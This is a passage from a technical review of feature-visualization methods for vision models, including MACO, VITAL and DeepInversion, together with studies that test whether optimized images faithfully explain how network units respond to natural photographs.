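| FlexiViT | Fourier | 1,815 | 250.25 | 40% |
| FlexiViT | Pixels | 1,866 | 247.12 | not reported |
| ResNet50V2 | MACO | 1,248 | 312.66 | 91% |
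| ResNet50V2 | Fourier | 1,837 | 318.15 | 38% |
| ResNet50V2 | Pixels | 1,933 | 346.41 | not reported |

MACO has the best result in every comparison, but the size of its lead depends on the score. On the ViT it cuts the plausibility distance by 40 per cent but the FID by only 6 per cent. Good image generators reach an FID below 10 on ImageNet, so by this measure MACO's images are still far from photographs. The FID values are also rough, because 500 images are too few to estimate a covariance matrix for 2,048 features well, and small samples push the FID up.

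Which network gives the best images also depends on the score. ResNet50V2 has the worst FID of the three networks but the best transferability. Its transferability may be high because the test classifiers have more in common with it than with a ViT. Five of the six are convolutional networks from before 2020, like ResNet50V2, and the sixth is ConvNeXt.

The Fourier method's score of 40 per cent on the ViT is surprisingly high, given that people find these images unreadable. Random guessing among 1,000 classes would be right 0.1 per cent of the time. The images must therefore contain a lot of information about the class that other networks can use but people can't see.

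### How much the fixed spectrum contributes

To test which parts of MACO matter, Fel and colleagues removed them one after another and measured the results on FlexiViT. Each MACO row below also lacks the parts removed in the rows above it. The plausibility values use a different scale from the previous table, so they are only comparable with each other.

| Version | Plausibility distance | FID | Logit |
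|---|---|---|---|
| Full MACO | 571.68 | 211.0 | 5.12 |
| No mask | 617.9 | 208.1 | 5.05 |
| No mask or crops | 680.1 | 299.2 | 8.18 |
| No mask, crops or noise | 707.3 | 324.5 | 11.7 |
| Full Fourier method | 673.3 | 259.0 | 3.22 |
| Fourier without transformations | 735.9 | 312.5 | 12.4 |

Without the mask, crops and noise, the logit rises from 5.12 to 11.7, while the FID worsens from 211.0 to 324.5. (The original table prints the changes in FID with a minus sign, as if they were improvements.) Fel and colleagues describe this as a trade-off, since the images that activate a logit most strongly are not the ones closest to photographs. Full MACO nevertheless has a higher logit and a lower FID than the full Fourier method.

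Removing the crops raises MACO's FID by 91.1, far more than any other change to the method. With only the fixed spectrum left, MACO has a worse FID than the Fourier method without transformations (324.5 against 312.5) and a slightly better plausibility distance. Its logit is almost as high, at 11.7 against 12.4. An optimizer that can't add energy at high frequencies can thus still raise the logit nearly as much, presumably with patterns that are just as hard to interpret.

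This is further evidence that the excess of high frequencies isn't the whole problem. MACO removes the excess completely, but without crops and noise the result is about as far from photographs as before. The fixed spectrum may still matter in combination with crops, but the experiment doesn't show whether it does, because it didn't test the Fourier method with MACO's crops. This comparison would be easy to run, since serre-lab's library offers a Fourier method with the same default crops and noise as its version of MACO.

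Fel and colleagues conclude that the mask has no significant effect on the scores. This seems right for the FID and the logit, but removing the mask worsens the plausibility distance by 46.2, more than removing the noise does (27.1).

### The study with 174 people

Fel and colleagues also included MACO in their study of how well people could predict what activates a network. They recruited 191 people online and excluded 17 who scored significantly below chance. Each of the remaining 174 was in one of four conditions: MACO with the mask, MACO without it, the Fourier method, or no images.

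Each participant completed 57 trials, covering 19 classes such as peacock, broccoli and cowboy boot for each of VGG16, ResNet50 and a ViT. Four synthesized images for a class logit appeared on the left (the control group saw an empty space), and two copies of one photograph appeared on the right, each with a square hiding a different part. One square was placed where it lowered the logit most, and the other hid a different object or another part of the same object. Participants had to choose the copy that the network "favored". The second square originally went wherever it left the logit highest, but this was often the background, and in a pilot study people who saw no synthesized images were right 83 per cent of the time.

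Both versions of MACO helped significantly more than the Fourier method and more than no images. The effects are measured as differences in log odds, where the odds are the chance of a correct answer divided by the chance of a wrong one. Compared with no images, MACO raised the log odds by 0.69 with the mask and 0.92 without it. If people were right 60 per cent of the time without images, MACO would raise that to about 75 per cent with the mask and 79 per cent without it.

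The Fourier method did not differ significantly from showing no images, but the published differences imply that it raised the log odds by about 0.26, equivalent to a rise from 60 to 66 per cent in the same example. The standard error was around 0.13 and the study corrected for multiple comparisons, so it could easily have missed a small benefit. MACO with the mask also did not differ significantly from MACO without it, so there is no evidence here that the mask helps people.

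The ViT's units were the hardest to predict, with log odds of a correct answer 0.49 lower than for ResNet50 and 0.35 lower than for VGG16. These figures include the control group, who saw no synthesized images, so the gap may be due as much to the networks and the covered photographs as to the quality of the ViT's visualizations.

MACO's benefit for ViTs in particular is also less clear than it seems. The researchers fitted one statistical model in which each method has the same effect on all three networks, and another in which the effect can vary. They chose the simpler model because it scored 11,481 on a standard criterion, where lower is better, and the other scored 11,482. This is practically a tie, and a separate estimate for the ViT would be more useful here than the pooled one.

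The task is fairly easy to pass without learning much about the network. Anyone who recognizes broccoli in the four images will choose the photograph in which broccoli is visible. The word "broccoli" or four photographs of it might have worked as well, but the experiment tested neither. Fel and colleagues acknowledge earlier research in which photographs explained convolutional networks better than synthesized images did.

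### Units inside the network

The three scores need a class with photographs to compare against, so they only work for logits. The human study also used only logits. For anything inside the network, the evidence for MACO consists of examples.

Fel and colleagues show images for channels in blocks 1, 2, 6 and 10 of FlexiViT and in several blocks of a ViT. They also use MACO for feature inversion, which searches for an image that produces the same activations at a given layer as a photograph does. The resulting image should keep what the network preserves at that layer and lose what it discards. But MACO also gives the image the average spectrum of ImageNet, whatever the photograph's own spectrum, so differences between the image and the photograph can come from MACO as well as from the network.

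MACO can also target a direction instead of a single unit. The researchers used CRAFT, a method that breaks a layer's activations into a small number of recurring directions called concepts, and made an image for each concept in a ResNet50. They published the results for all 1,000 ImageNet classes on the Lens website, which shows each image with the photograph crops that most activate the concept. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), Fel's thesis, recommends repeating the human study with such directions because of superposition.

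Fel and colleagues noticed "phantom objects" in some of the ViT visualizations and took these as a sign that the model recognizes objects regardless of hue, perhaps because its training included random colour changes. A simple test would be to change the hue of ordinary photographs and measure the logits.

### One spectrum for every unit

MACO gives every image the same average spectrum, whether the unit responds to sharks, brick walls or fine stripes. A photograph of regular stripes can have most of its energy in a few waves. In a MACO image, if magnitudes are inversely proportional to frequency, a wave that repeats 20 times across 512 pixels has only about 0.01 per cent of the energy. The optimizer can line up neighbouring waves to make a small patch of stripes, but it can't fill the picture with them. MACO therefore probably works worst for units that respond to simple textures, which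 are common in early blocks. Magnitude can also matter more than phase for these textures.

A more specific spectrum might help. For a texture unit, one could average the magnitudes over its top-activating images instead of all of ImageNet, although the visualization would then depend more on the dataset. *Feature Accentuation* (2024) starts from a real photograph and uses that photograph's magnitudes. It still reports that MACO's images are slightly noisier and lower in contrast than the Fourier method's, and describes MACO as over-constrained in that setting.

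A natural spectrum also only weakly guarantees a natural image. MACO's cloudy starting image meets the constraint perfectly, and so does every image after it, readable or not. The magnitudes don't determine whether the edges join up into an animal or how many heads the animal has.

MACO may also suppress patterns that matter to the network. If a ViT unit responds to fine patterns that are rare in photographs, an accurate visualization might need to include them. Fel and colleagues accept that showing a spurious feature, one that the network relies on although it is unrelated to the class, may require an image with an unnatural spectrum. Such an image would score worse on their metrics even if it were more informative about the network.

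## VITAL: matching the activation statistics of real images

VITAL compares a synthetic image's activations in a ViT with those of real photographs. This is stricter than fixing the frequency spectrum, because activations also depend on shapes and objects. DeepInversion used the same idea earlier, but it relied on stored activation statistics that a standard ViT doesn't have.

### DeepInversion and its stored statistics

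In *Dreaming to Distill*, Yin, Molchanov and colleagues (2019) wanted to train a new network from an old one without the original photographs, so they needed synthetic images realistic enough to replace those photographs. Most convolutional networks store a useful summary of their training data in their batch-normalization layers. During training, each of these layers rescales every channel using the mean and variance of its activations over a batch of images, and keeps running averages of both for use after training.

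DeepInversion starts from noise and minimizes a classification loss for the chosen class, the usual penalties on total variation and pixel size, and a third penalty:

$$R_{\text{feature}} = \sum_l \|\mu_l - m_l\|_2 + \sum_l \|\sigma_l^2 - s_l\|_2$$

Here *μ_l* and *σ_l*² are the mean and variance of every channel in layer *l* over a batch of synthetic images, and *m_l* and *s_l* are the stored values. If a channel averaged 0.4 on the training photographs, an adversarial pattern that pushes its average to 3 adds a large penalty.

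Yin and colleagues synthesized images with ResNet-50, with and without the penalty, and gave them to VGG-11. It correctly classified 80.1 per cent of the images made with the penalty and 6.7 per cent of those made without it.

ViTs normally use layer normalization instead. This computes a mean and variance from the numbers in a single token, uses them once and discards them, so the trained model has no record of its typical activations. *Plug-In Inversion* (Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues, 2022) gives this as the reason DeepInversion's penalty cannot be applied to ViTs. Its method needs no statistics or photographs. It optimizes a small patch at the centre of the image, then enlarges it in seven stages while randomly shifting the image and changing its colours. On average, other networks correctly classified 77.0 per cent of the images it produced from ViT-B/32, against 35.2 per cent for DeepInversion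 without the penalty.

Anyone with suitable photographs can compute the statistics instead. *InvCoSS* (2025), a method for training medical image models, computes means and variances for a ViT's blocks by running the training set through the trained model once. VITAL also uses photographs but compares whole distributions of activations.

### Sorting the activations

Two sets of activations can have the same mean and variance but differ in important ways. For example, (0, 0, 3) and (2, 2, −1) both have a mean of 1 and a variance of 2, but the first has one strong activation and the second has two moderate ones. DeepInversion's penalty would treat them as equal. The mean and variance fully describe a distribution only if it is Gaussian, and *Exact Feature Distribution Matching for Arbitrary Style Transfer and Domain Generalization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022) shows that real activations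 often aren't. Its method, originally used to give a photograph the style of a painting, matches the sorted activation values directly.

Görgün, Schiele and Fischer adapted this for feature visualization in *VITAL*. For a class logit, they pick 50 random training photographs of the class as references. For a unit inside the network, they cut training photographs into 64-pixel patches, resize them, and keep the 50 that activate the unit most, at most one per photograph.

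The computer runs the references through the network and records their activations in several layers. For each channel, it lists the values at all positions in the image, sorts them, and averages the sorted lists across the references. It then does the same for the synthetic image, which starts as noise, and penalizes the difference:

$$\mathcal{L}_{SM} = \sum_l \frac{w_l}{C_l P_l}\sum_{c=1}^{C_l}\sum_{i=1}^{P_l}\Big(z_{(i)} - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} y^{\,n}_{(i)}\Big)^2$$

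Here, *z*₍ᵢ₎ is the *i*-th smallest activation of channel *c* in layer *l* for the synthetic image, and *y*ⁿ₍ᵢ₎ is the corresponding activation for reference *n*. The layer has *C_l* channels and *P_l* positions, and *w_l* is its weight.

Suppose a channel has the activations (5, 1, 3) at three positions of the synthetic image and (2, 0, 7) in a single reference. Sorted, these become (1, 3, 5) and (0, 2, 7). The smallest value, 1, should therefore move to 0, the middle value from 3 to 2, and the largest from 5 to 7. Back in the original order, the target is (7, 0, 2), and the loss is

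$$\frac{(5-7)^2 + (1-0)^2 + (3-2)^2}{3} = 2$$

The derivatives with respect to the three activations are −4/3, 2/3 and 2/3, so gradient descent raises the first and lowers the other two. Backpropagation converts these into changes to the pixels. Sorting allows the object to appear anywhere, because without it the strong activation would have to move to the third position to match the reference.

Matching sorted activations also discourages repetition. If an eye detector is strongly active at two of 196 positions in a typical dog photograph, an image covered with twenty eyes has far too many high values to match. In a ViT with high-norm tokens, sorting should similarly prevent the optimizer from creating many more of these tokens than the reference images contain.

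For class logits, VITAL's loss consists of the sorted differences and, where needed, small penalties on total variation and pixel size. It has no term that maximizes the logit. VITAL also applies random shifts during optimization and uses a transparency mask like MACO's. An image takes about 40 seconds, compared with 23 to 28 for MACO.

Matching each channel separately loses information about how features fit together. Deeper layers partly compensate because their activations depend on how features are arranged over larger areas of the image. In tests on ResNet50, matching only early layers produced colours and textures, and adding later layers produced shapes but also more high-frequency noise. Görgün and colleagues still found unrealistic structure in the images generated for a Persian cat with ResNet50 and a husky with a ViT. They compare the style of some images to Édouard Manet's paintings.

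Averaging the references causes another problem when they fall into distinct groups. If a channel's highest activation is 10 in half of them and 0 in the rest, the target is 5, which fits neither group. One ResNet50 channel, for example, responds to both mattresses and race cars. For such channels, Görgün and colleagues cluster 1,000 patches and make a separate image for each cluster.

### Removing the background with relevance scores

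Patches that activate an ear detector may also contain grass. Matching all their activations would put grass in the picture even if grass doesn't affect the detector. When visualizing units inside the network, VITAL therefore multiplies each activation by a relevance score before sorting.

The scores come from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which starts with the target unit's activation and divides it among the inputs that produced it, layer by layer. Suppose the ear detector adds up three channels with these activations and weights:

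| Channel | Activation | Weight | Relevance | Activation × relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointed shapes | 3 | 2 | 6 | 18 |
| Fur | 4 | 0.5 | 2 | 8 |
| Grass | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

VITAL sorts and matches the products in the last column. Grass has the highest activation but contributes nothing, so its product is zero. Any grass in the synthetic image also has a product of zero, so the loss neither rewards nor penalizes it. With relevance weighting, the loss therefore doesn't push the optimization to draw a background, and the transparency mask can hide any noise left there.

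### The results on large ViTs

Görgün and colleagues tested class images from three convolutional networks and two large ViTs with patches of 16 and 32 pixels. They measured how often the network under study assigned an image to the intended class, and how often a separate CLIP model chose the right class name. They also computed the FID, or distance from real photographs, in two feature spaces. These are the results for the ViTs, including those for Plug-In Inversion, which appear only in *VITAL*'s supplement:

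| Network | Method | Intended class | CLIP | FID, ResNet50 features | FID, the ViT's features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L-16 | VITAL | 99.80% | 68.17% | 128.02 | 126.29 |
| ViT-L-16 | MACO | 44.33% | 3.93% | 371.54 | 946.96 |
| ViT-L-16 | Fourier | 25.30% | 1.67% | 447.56 | 990.51 |
| ViT-L-16 | Plug-In Inversion | 100.00% | 15.70% | 274.28 | 537.32 |
| ViT-L-32 | VITAL | 89.60% | 55.97% | 174.31 | 147.33 |
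| ViT-L-32 | MACO | 24.87% | 17.53% | 280.77 | 2,318.90 |
| ViT-L-32 | Fourier | 17.03% | 10.30% | 331.86 | 1,983.09 |
| ViT-L-32 | Plug-In Inversion | 100.00% | 38.47% | 270.20 | 293.02 |

The CLIP scores are the best evidence for VITAL's readability, since none of these methods used CLIP to make the images. On ViT-L-16, VITAL scored slightly higher than real photographs, which reached 64.78 per cent. Photographs vary and can show an object from an odd angle, while VITAL produces something close to the average of its references. The score therefore measures how recognizable the class is, and an image could score perfectly while being full of things that don't affect the logit.

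The FID is harder to interpret because the ranking of methods can change with the network used to compute it. On ViT-L-32, MACO scored worse than the Fourier method with the ViT's own features but better with ResNet50's. Using the ViT's features also favours VITAL, whose loss matches activations in that same network. The paper's main text describes its FID as based on ResNet50, but the values it reports for the ViTs were computed with their own features.

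This re-test also comes close to isolating the effect of MACO's fixed magnitude spectrum, which the original work did not do. Görgün and colleagues gave the Fourier method the same crops and noise as MACO, so the fixed spectrum was the main remaining difference. MACO had the higher CLIP score on all five networks, and four of them recognized its images more often. Fixing the magnitudes therefore seems to help, but much less than matching activations does.

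MACO's scores are nevertheless surprisingly low for a method that directly maximizes the logit. Its small crops may be one reason, since a classifier normally sees the whole image. Resolution may be another, since Görgün and colleagues made their MACO images for ViTs 224 pixels wide, while Fel and colleagues used 512. But when Görgün and colleagues tried 1,024 pixels on the convolutional networks, the accuracy fell further.

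Plug-In Inversion deserves more attention than it gets. It had perfect accuracy on both ViTs and more than twice MACO's CLIP score, without using any reference photographs. VITAL's CLIP score was clearly higher still, but MACO is evidently not the strongest alternative to VITAL for class images from a ViT.

DeepInversion also works on ResNet50, where its images had a better FID than VITAL's (35.76 against 58.79; lower is better) but a much worse CLIP score (29.90 against 66.62 per cent). DeepInversion is sensitive to batch size because only the batch as a whole has to match the stored statistics. With a single image per batch, its CLIP score was 4.73 per cent. Görgün and colleagues used batches of 64, while Yin and colleagues used 1,216 for their main ImageNet experiments.

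It is hard to know how much of VITAL's advantage comes from sorting, because VITAL also uses references from one class, whereas the stored statistics cover the whole training set. Matching only the means and variances of the same 50 photographs would separate the two effects, and this test would work on a ViT.

### Two studies with people

In the main study, the 58 participants rated images of ten classes and ten inner units, and described nine class images. VITAL received roughly ten times as many ratings of 4 or 5 out of 5 as the other methods, for both classes and inner units. A text encoder measured the similarity between each description and the correct class. Ninety-five per cent of the similarities were above about 0.5 for VITAL, compared with about 0.25 for MACO and DeepInversion.

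The description task is convincing evidence of readability, but it doesn't cover ViTs, since DeepInversion cannot make images from a standard ViT. The task with inner units is weaker evidence because VITAL builds its images to resemble top-activating patches, and participants rated how well the images matched such patches.

A second study used the same type of protocol as the MACO study. Its 42 participants looked at visualizations of ResNet50 units and chose which of two photographs would activate each unit more. For four class units, they chose correctly every time with VITAL or DeepInversion, 92.86 per cent of the time with MACO and 90.48 per cent with the Fourier method. For nine inner units, they chose correctly 95.24 per cent of the time with VITAL, 88.89 per cent with MACO and 87.30 per cent with the Fourier method.

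These differences are small. The percentages are consistent with 42 answers per method for class units and 126 for inner units, so VITAL's lead over MACO is three answers for class units and eight for inner units. Participants also did well with every method, and the study didn't compare them with people who saw no synthesized images. The study shows that VITAL's images are at least as useful for this task as MACO's, but doesn't establish a large advantage.

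Görgün and colleagues also measured how strongly the images activate 90 inner units of ResNet50. For each unit, they compared synthetic images with the 50 ImageNet photographs that activate it most. The AUC is the chance that a random synthetic image activates the unit more than a random one of these photographs. It was 0.56 for VITAL, 0.26 for MACO and 0.31 for Fourier, so VITAL's images activate the units about as strongly as these photographs do. The AUC covers only the unit's own activation, while path similarity also compares the layers before it.

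All the published results for inner units come from ResNet50, as the conference talk on *VITAL* also makes clear. The evidence on ViTs covers only class logits.

### Does the image show the unit or the references?

The main objection to VITAL is that its images may show what the reference photographs have in common instead of what the unit uses. For class logits, the concern follows from the loss, which doesn't include the logit. Swapping the final-layer weights for "tiger" and "teapot" wouldn't change the activations in earlier layers, so VITAL would still draw a tiger for the "tiger" logit, even though that logit would now respond to teapots.

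Checking which class the network assigns to the image would expose a swap like this, and the high accuracies in the table rule out such errors for most classes. But the check wouldn't reveal that a detail is irrelevant to the network. If every photograph of a boat contains water, VITAL will tend to draw water whether or not the boat logit depends on it.

When Görgün and colleagues applied relevance weighting to ResNet50's logit for "agaric", a type of mushroom, the cap and the colour of the spores remained, but the stem largely disappeared. If LRP's relevance scores are right, the ordinary VITAL image includes a stem that the network hardly uses. They describe this as a trade-off between an image that people can easily understand and one that is faithful to the network's reasoning. For their class images, including all those from ViTs, they chose the unweighted version, which is easier to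 understand.

They also varied the references for class images from ResNet50:

| References | CLIP | FID | Intended class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 training photographs | 66.62% | 58.79 | 99.90% |
| 5 training photographs | 57.60% | 40.30 | 99.47% |
| Photographs from the test set | 61.63% | 65.93 | 99.27% |
| With 5 photographs of other classes | 61.03% | 72.73 | 99.97% |
| With 20 photographs of other classes | 47.30% | 113.30 | 99.93% |

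VITAL evidently doesn't need photographs that the network saw in training, and a few mislabelled ones don't ruin the result. But the objection concerns details that all the references share. A different set of boat photographs, for example, would still show water. When the references included photographs of other classes, the images became less recognizable although the network had not changed, which shows how closely the images follow the references. Completely random references gave incoherent images. The network's accuracy stayed above 99 per cent throughout, so this score barely changes even when a fifth or more of the references are wrong.

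A direct test could add a detail that the unit is known to ignore to every reference image, such as a small symbol in a corner of each boat photograph, after confirming that removing the symbol doesn't change the boat logit. A method that shows only what the unit uses should leave the symbol out of its visualization. Running the test with and without relevance weighting would show how much the weighting helps.

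The same concern applies to conclusions about inner units. Görgün and colleagues used LRP to find the three channels in ResNet50's last hidden layer that matter most for "pineapple". VITAL's images for these channels showed groups of fruit, which the researchers interpret as a sign of overfitting, since many training photographs show several pineapples. But the references for these channels probably include such photographs too. Measuring the channels' activations for one pineapple and for several would better test whether they respond to groups.

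Relevance weighting is also harder on a ViT. LRP's basic rule suits a layer that adds up weighted inputs, as in the ear example. In an attention layer, the weights also depend on the image, so the method needs a rule for how much relevance they receive. A patch of grass might affect an ear detector only by drawing attention away from another patch, and a rule that holds the attention weights fixed would miss this effect. Görgün and colleagues suggest AttnLRP, a version of LRP designed for transformers, but leave it and CLIP's ViTs to future work.

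The choice of rule would matter more for CLIP and DINOv3 than for an ImageNet classifier. Their units have no class labels from which to choose references, so VITAL would have to use top-activating patches and relevance scores, a combination that Görgün and colleagues tested only on ResNet50. CLIP may pose another problem. *The Explainability Illusion* (2026) measured how well the information in individual patches agrees with a model's overall prediction, and reported scores of 98.4 per cent for a ViT-B/16 classifier, 22.5 per cent for SigLIP-B/32 and even less for several OpenCLIP models. A relevance method that works on a ViT classifier could therefore highlight the wrong patches in a CLIP-type model, and VITAL would then draw the wrong parts of its references.

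## Testing whether optimized images activate units as natural images do

A synthesized image can activate a unit strongly and still be a poor guide to how the unit behaves on photographs. There are four separate questions to ask about such an image: whether it activates the unit within the range that photographs produce, whether earlier layers respond to it as they do to photographs, whether it looks real, and whether it helps a person predict what activates the unit. The answers can differ for the same image. For example, a realistic picture of a dog would mislead people about a unit that responds to grass.

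### The natural activation range

A range check compares the unit's activation for the optimized image with its activations for a large set of photographs. As an invented example, suppose a unit's activation has a mean of 0.4 on photographs, a standard deviation of 0.6 and a maximum of 4.0. One optimized image reaches 3.6 and another reaches 19. Their standard scores, which count standard deviations above the mean, are

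$$\frac{3.6-0.4}{0.6}\approx 5.3, \qquad \frac{19-0.4}{0.6}=31$$

One optimized image activates the unit at 3.6, which is 0.9 times the natural maximum of 4.0 and therefore within the natural range. The other activates it at 19, or 4.75 times the maximum. That is so far outside the range that the image may show how the unit behaves on inputs that never occur in practice.

Standard scores can mislead on their own because many units are nearly inactive on most photographs and very active on a few. A normal distribution exceeds 5.3 standard deviations only about once in 20 million draws, but the strongest photograph in this example has a score of 6. The number of photographs that activate the unit more than the optimized image does is more informative. The ratio to the maximum also has a weakness, because it depends on the size of the dataset, and a larger one will often contain a photograph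 that activates the unit more.

Optimized images can push activations far beyond the range that natural images produce. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, compared images made with the 2017 recipe with top-activating photographs for 45 channels of InceptionV1. The synthesized images almost always activated the channels about ten times as strongly as the photographs did.

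Repetition may account for part of this gap, because the researchers averaged each channel over all positions. Suppose a channel has an activation of 4 at 10 of 196 positions in a photograph and zero elsewhere, so its average is 0.2. If an optimized image repeats the same pattern at 150 positions, the average rises to 3.1, about 15 times as high, even though the activation at each position is still at most 4. Reporting the highest activation at any position alongside the average would distinguish repetition from unnaturally strong activation at individual positions.

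In *VITAL*'s ResNet50 test, however, images from the Fourier method usually activated units less than top-activating photographs did. The two studies used different networks and settings, so one has to check the activation range for each set of visualizations.

An optimized image can produce an activation within the range of natural images and still be uninformative. When Borowski and colleagues stopped the optimization once the activation matched that of photographs, the resulting images had much less colour contrast than normal visualizations and showed hardly any meaningful features.

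This is possible because a unit can reach the same activation in many ways. Suppose a photograph of a dog brings the invented unit to 3.6 through two inputs, with fur contributing 2.4 and ears 1.2. A noisy image could also reach 3.6 by slightly activating 72 unrelated inputs that contribute 0.05 each. The unit's activation is the same in both cases, so the difference is visible only in earlier layers.

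Some researchers want visualizations to activate units more strongly than natural images do. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, required every visualization to activate its unit at least as strongly as the photograph that activated it most. This guards against failed optimization, since an image that activates a unit less than a photograph does can't be the image that activates it most. But the requirement sets no upper limit on activation, so it can't show that the unit behaves as it does on natural images.

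### Path similarity

Someone with access to a network can alter it so that its visualizations are misleading. Geirhos and colleagues (ICML 2024) asked whether ordinary networks have a similar problem. They reasoned that a good visualization of "cat" should activate roughly the same units throughout the network as photographs of cats do.

To measure this, they took all the activations in a layer for each of two images and computed Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the order of the values rather than their size. For layer *l*, let *S_l* be the average correlation between two photographs of the same class, *D_l* the average for photographs of different classes, and *V_l* the average for a visualization and a photograph of the same class. The normalized path similarity is

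$$P_l = \frac{V_l - D_l}{S_l - D_l}$$

Path similarity is 1 when the visualization is as similar to photographs of its class as they are to each other, and 0 when it is no more similar to them than photographs of other classes are. Suppose the average correlation is 0.30 between photographs of the same class, 0.20 between photographs of different classes, and 0.22 between the visualization and photographs of its class. The path similarity is then (0.22 − 0.20)/(0.30 − 0.20) = 0.2.

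Geirhos and colleagues tested class logits in InceptionV1, because it is clear what a class logit should respond to. They chose ten ImageNet classes at random, made ten visualizations for each with the 2017 recipe, and left out photographs that the network misclassified. InceptionV1 has 138 layers and sub-layers, the largest with 802,816 values. They estimated that comparing every pair of validation photographs would take about 1,800 years, so they compared only a sample.

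Path similarity was close to zero through roughly the first two thirds of the layers, meaning that a visualization of a cat was about as similar to photographs of cats as photographs of pizzas or aeroplanes were. The similarity rose in the last third. Pearson correlation and cosine similarity gave the same pattern.

Geirhos and colleagues accept that a visualization may differ from photographs in low-level details, but the similarity was also low in middle layers, which supposedly respond to parts of objects. They therefore conclude that feature visualization does not explain how networks process natural images. The evidence is strong for this visualization method on this network, but the conclusion is broad for a test of only ten classes and one kind of unit.

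A good visualization can also score low because it leaves out the background. Most photographs of sharks contain blue water, which activates many units in the early and middle layers. A visualization that correctly isolates the shark would lack those activations and score lower. Repeating the comparison with the photographs' backgrounds blanked out would show how much the background affects the score.

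The normalization can also be unstable. If the correlations for same-class and different-class photographs differ by only 0.02, an error of 0.01 in the visualization's correlation changes its score by 0.5. Geirhos and colleagues excluded layers where this difference was below 0.01 and smoothed the curve across neighbouring layers, so the overall trend is more reliable than the value for any one layer.

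They describe the test as necessary but not sufficient, since an image can pass it and still be misleading. For example, a rank correlation ignores scale. The activations (1, 2, 3) and (10, 20, 30) are perfectly correlated, so an image could have high path similarity with activations far outside the natural range. It therefore makes sense to report both measures. *Feature Accentuation* used the same path measure and found higher scores for images optimized from a photograph.

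### What the maximum of a function reveals

Geirhos and colleagues also proved a limit on what anyone can infer from a maximizing image. They treat a unit as a function *f* that takes an image of *d* numbers between 0 and 1 and returns an activation between 0 and 1. An ideal visualization gives an observer the images with the lowest and highest activations, and the values of those activations. The observer then uses some rule *D* to predict the activation for every other image.

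One simple rule is to ignore the images and always guess the midpoint between the lowest and highest activation. This guess is never wrong by more than half the range. The theorem shows that no rule can guarantee anything better. For every rule *D* and every unit *f*, there is another unit *f′* of the same general type that has exactly the same visualization and satisfies

$$\max_x \big|f'(x) - D(x)\big| \;\ge\; \frac{f'_{\max}-f'_{\min}}{2}$$

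This holds for arbitrary functions and for neural networks, including networks trained to minimize their error on data. It also holds if the observer knows that the function is monotonic or consists of linear pieces. A companion theorem shows that the observer can't even reliably tell whether a new image's activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

Even a plain weighted sum can be ambiguous. Consider two units that look at only two pixels, with brightnesses *u* and *v*:

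$$f_A = 0.99u + 0.01(1-v), \qquad f_B = 0.01u + 0.99(1-v)$$

Both units reach their maximum of 1 when *u* is white and *v* is black, and their minimum of 0 when the colours are reversed, so their visualizations are identical. But if both pixels are white, *f_A* is 0.99 and *f_B* is 0.01. The maximizing image shows the best value for each pixel, but not how much each pixel affects the activation.

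An observer can predict a unit's activations from its extremes under strong assumptions. If the unit is a linear function of a single number, its minimum and maximum determine the whole line. If the observer knows that the activation changes slowly enough from one image to the next, they can tell which extreme a new activation is closer to. A typical unit in a large image model satisfies neither assumption.

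The theorem covers the worst case over all possible images, including static, so it gives no guarantee about how often an observer will be wrong in practice. Geirhos and colleagues note that their counterexamples are simple functions, which training could plausibly produce, but they leave open how common such functions are in trained networks. People whose assumptions happen to fit the network can therefore do better than chance without contradicting the theorem.

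The same kind of limit applies to top-activating photographs, because a unit's activations for nine photographs don't determine its activation for other images without further assumptions. The theorem is thus a good reason to test any interpretation on new images, but it isn't a reason to prefer photographs over synthesized images.

If simple functions are easier to infer from their maximum, units that behave more linearly should be easier to interpret. Geirhos and colleagues checked this with 84 InceptionV1 units. They started from top-activating photographs, optimized each one further, and measured how sharply the gradient turned between steps. They report preliminary evidence that units whose gradient turned less tend to be easier for people to interpret, with a rank correlation of −0.36.

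### Can people predict the unit?

Borowski and colleagues tested whether synthesized images help people predict how channels in InceptionV1 behave. On each trial, participants saw nine images that strongly activate a channel and nine that have the opposite effect. They then chose which of two new photographs from ImageNet's validation set would activate the channel more. One was among the most activating photographs in the set and the other was among the least.

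Ten people familiar with convolutional networks took part in the main experiment. They were right 82 per cent of the time when the examples were synthesized images and 92 per cent when they were photographs. Without examples, they were close to chance. Their correct answers came about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs. A second experiment had 23 participants, 13 of whom were not familiar with convolutional networks, and the experts did no better than the others. Hand-picked channels were not significantly easier than random ones.

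Photographs may have an unfair advantage in this task, because people can match them to other photographs by general appearance. Borowski and colleagues reply that explanations are meant to show how units respond to natural images. This is reasonable, but someone who sees nine photographs of birds can choose the new photograph with a bird without knowing whether the unit responds to feathers, beaks or sky.

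Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) came closer to testing this in a later experiment, reported in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* Much as in the MACO study, they asked people which of two partly covered copies of a photograph would activate an InceptionV1 unit more. They placed the covering square where it lowered the activation most in one copy and least in the other. If synthesized images isolate what causes the activation, they should help more than photographs do in this task.

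Five groups of 50 people took part online. Four groups saw either synthesized images, photographs, a mixture of both, or photographs blurred everywhere except at the most important patch, and the fifth saw no examples. Participants who saw synthesized images answered correctly 67 per cent of the time, about the same as the 66 to 67 per cent for those who saw other kinds of example. Participants without examples were still correct 60 per cent of the time, and always choosing the copy in which the main object was less covered would have been correct 63 per cent of the time.

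| Task | Synthesized images | Photographs | No examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the more activating photograph, main experiment | 82% | 92% | Close to 50% |
| Same task, second experiment, nine images of each kind | 72% | 91% | Not tested |
| Same task, second experiment, one strongly activating image | 64% | 73% | Not tested |
| Choose between two covered copies | 67% | 66–67% | 60% |

Synthesized images provided some information in both tasks, but never more than photographs did. However, the covered-photograph task can't test fine distinctions, because each square was 90 pixels wide and covered about a sixth of a 224-by-224-pixel image. It would often hide a dog's eyes and much of its face, so the task could not show whether a visualization had correctly singled out the eyes.

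The 2023 study by Zimmermann and colleagues extended the comparison to nine models, using a task similar to that of Borowski and colleagues. They collected about 76,000 usable responses for 767 units, with 30 people judging each unit. Participants scored around 80 per cent with photographs for all nine models, but they scored lower for ConvNeXt and the ViTs than for GoogLeNet, the oldest model in the study. They scored higher with photographs than with synthesized images for every model tested with both.

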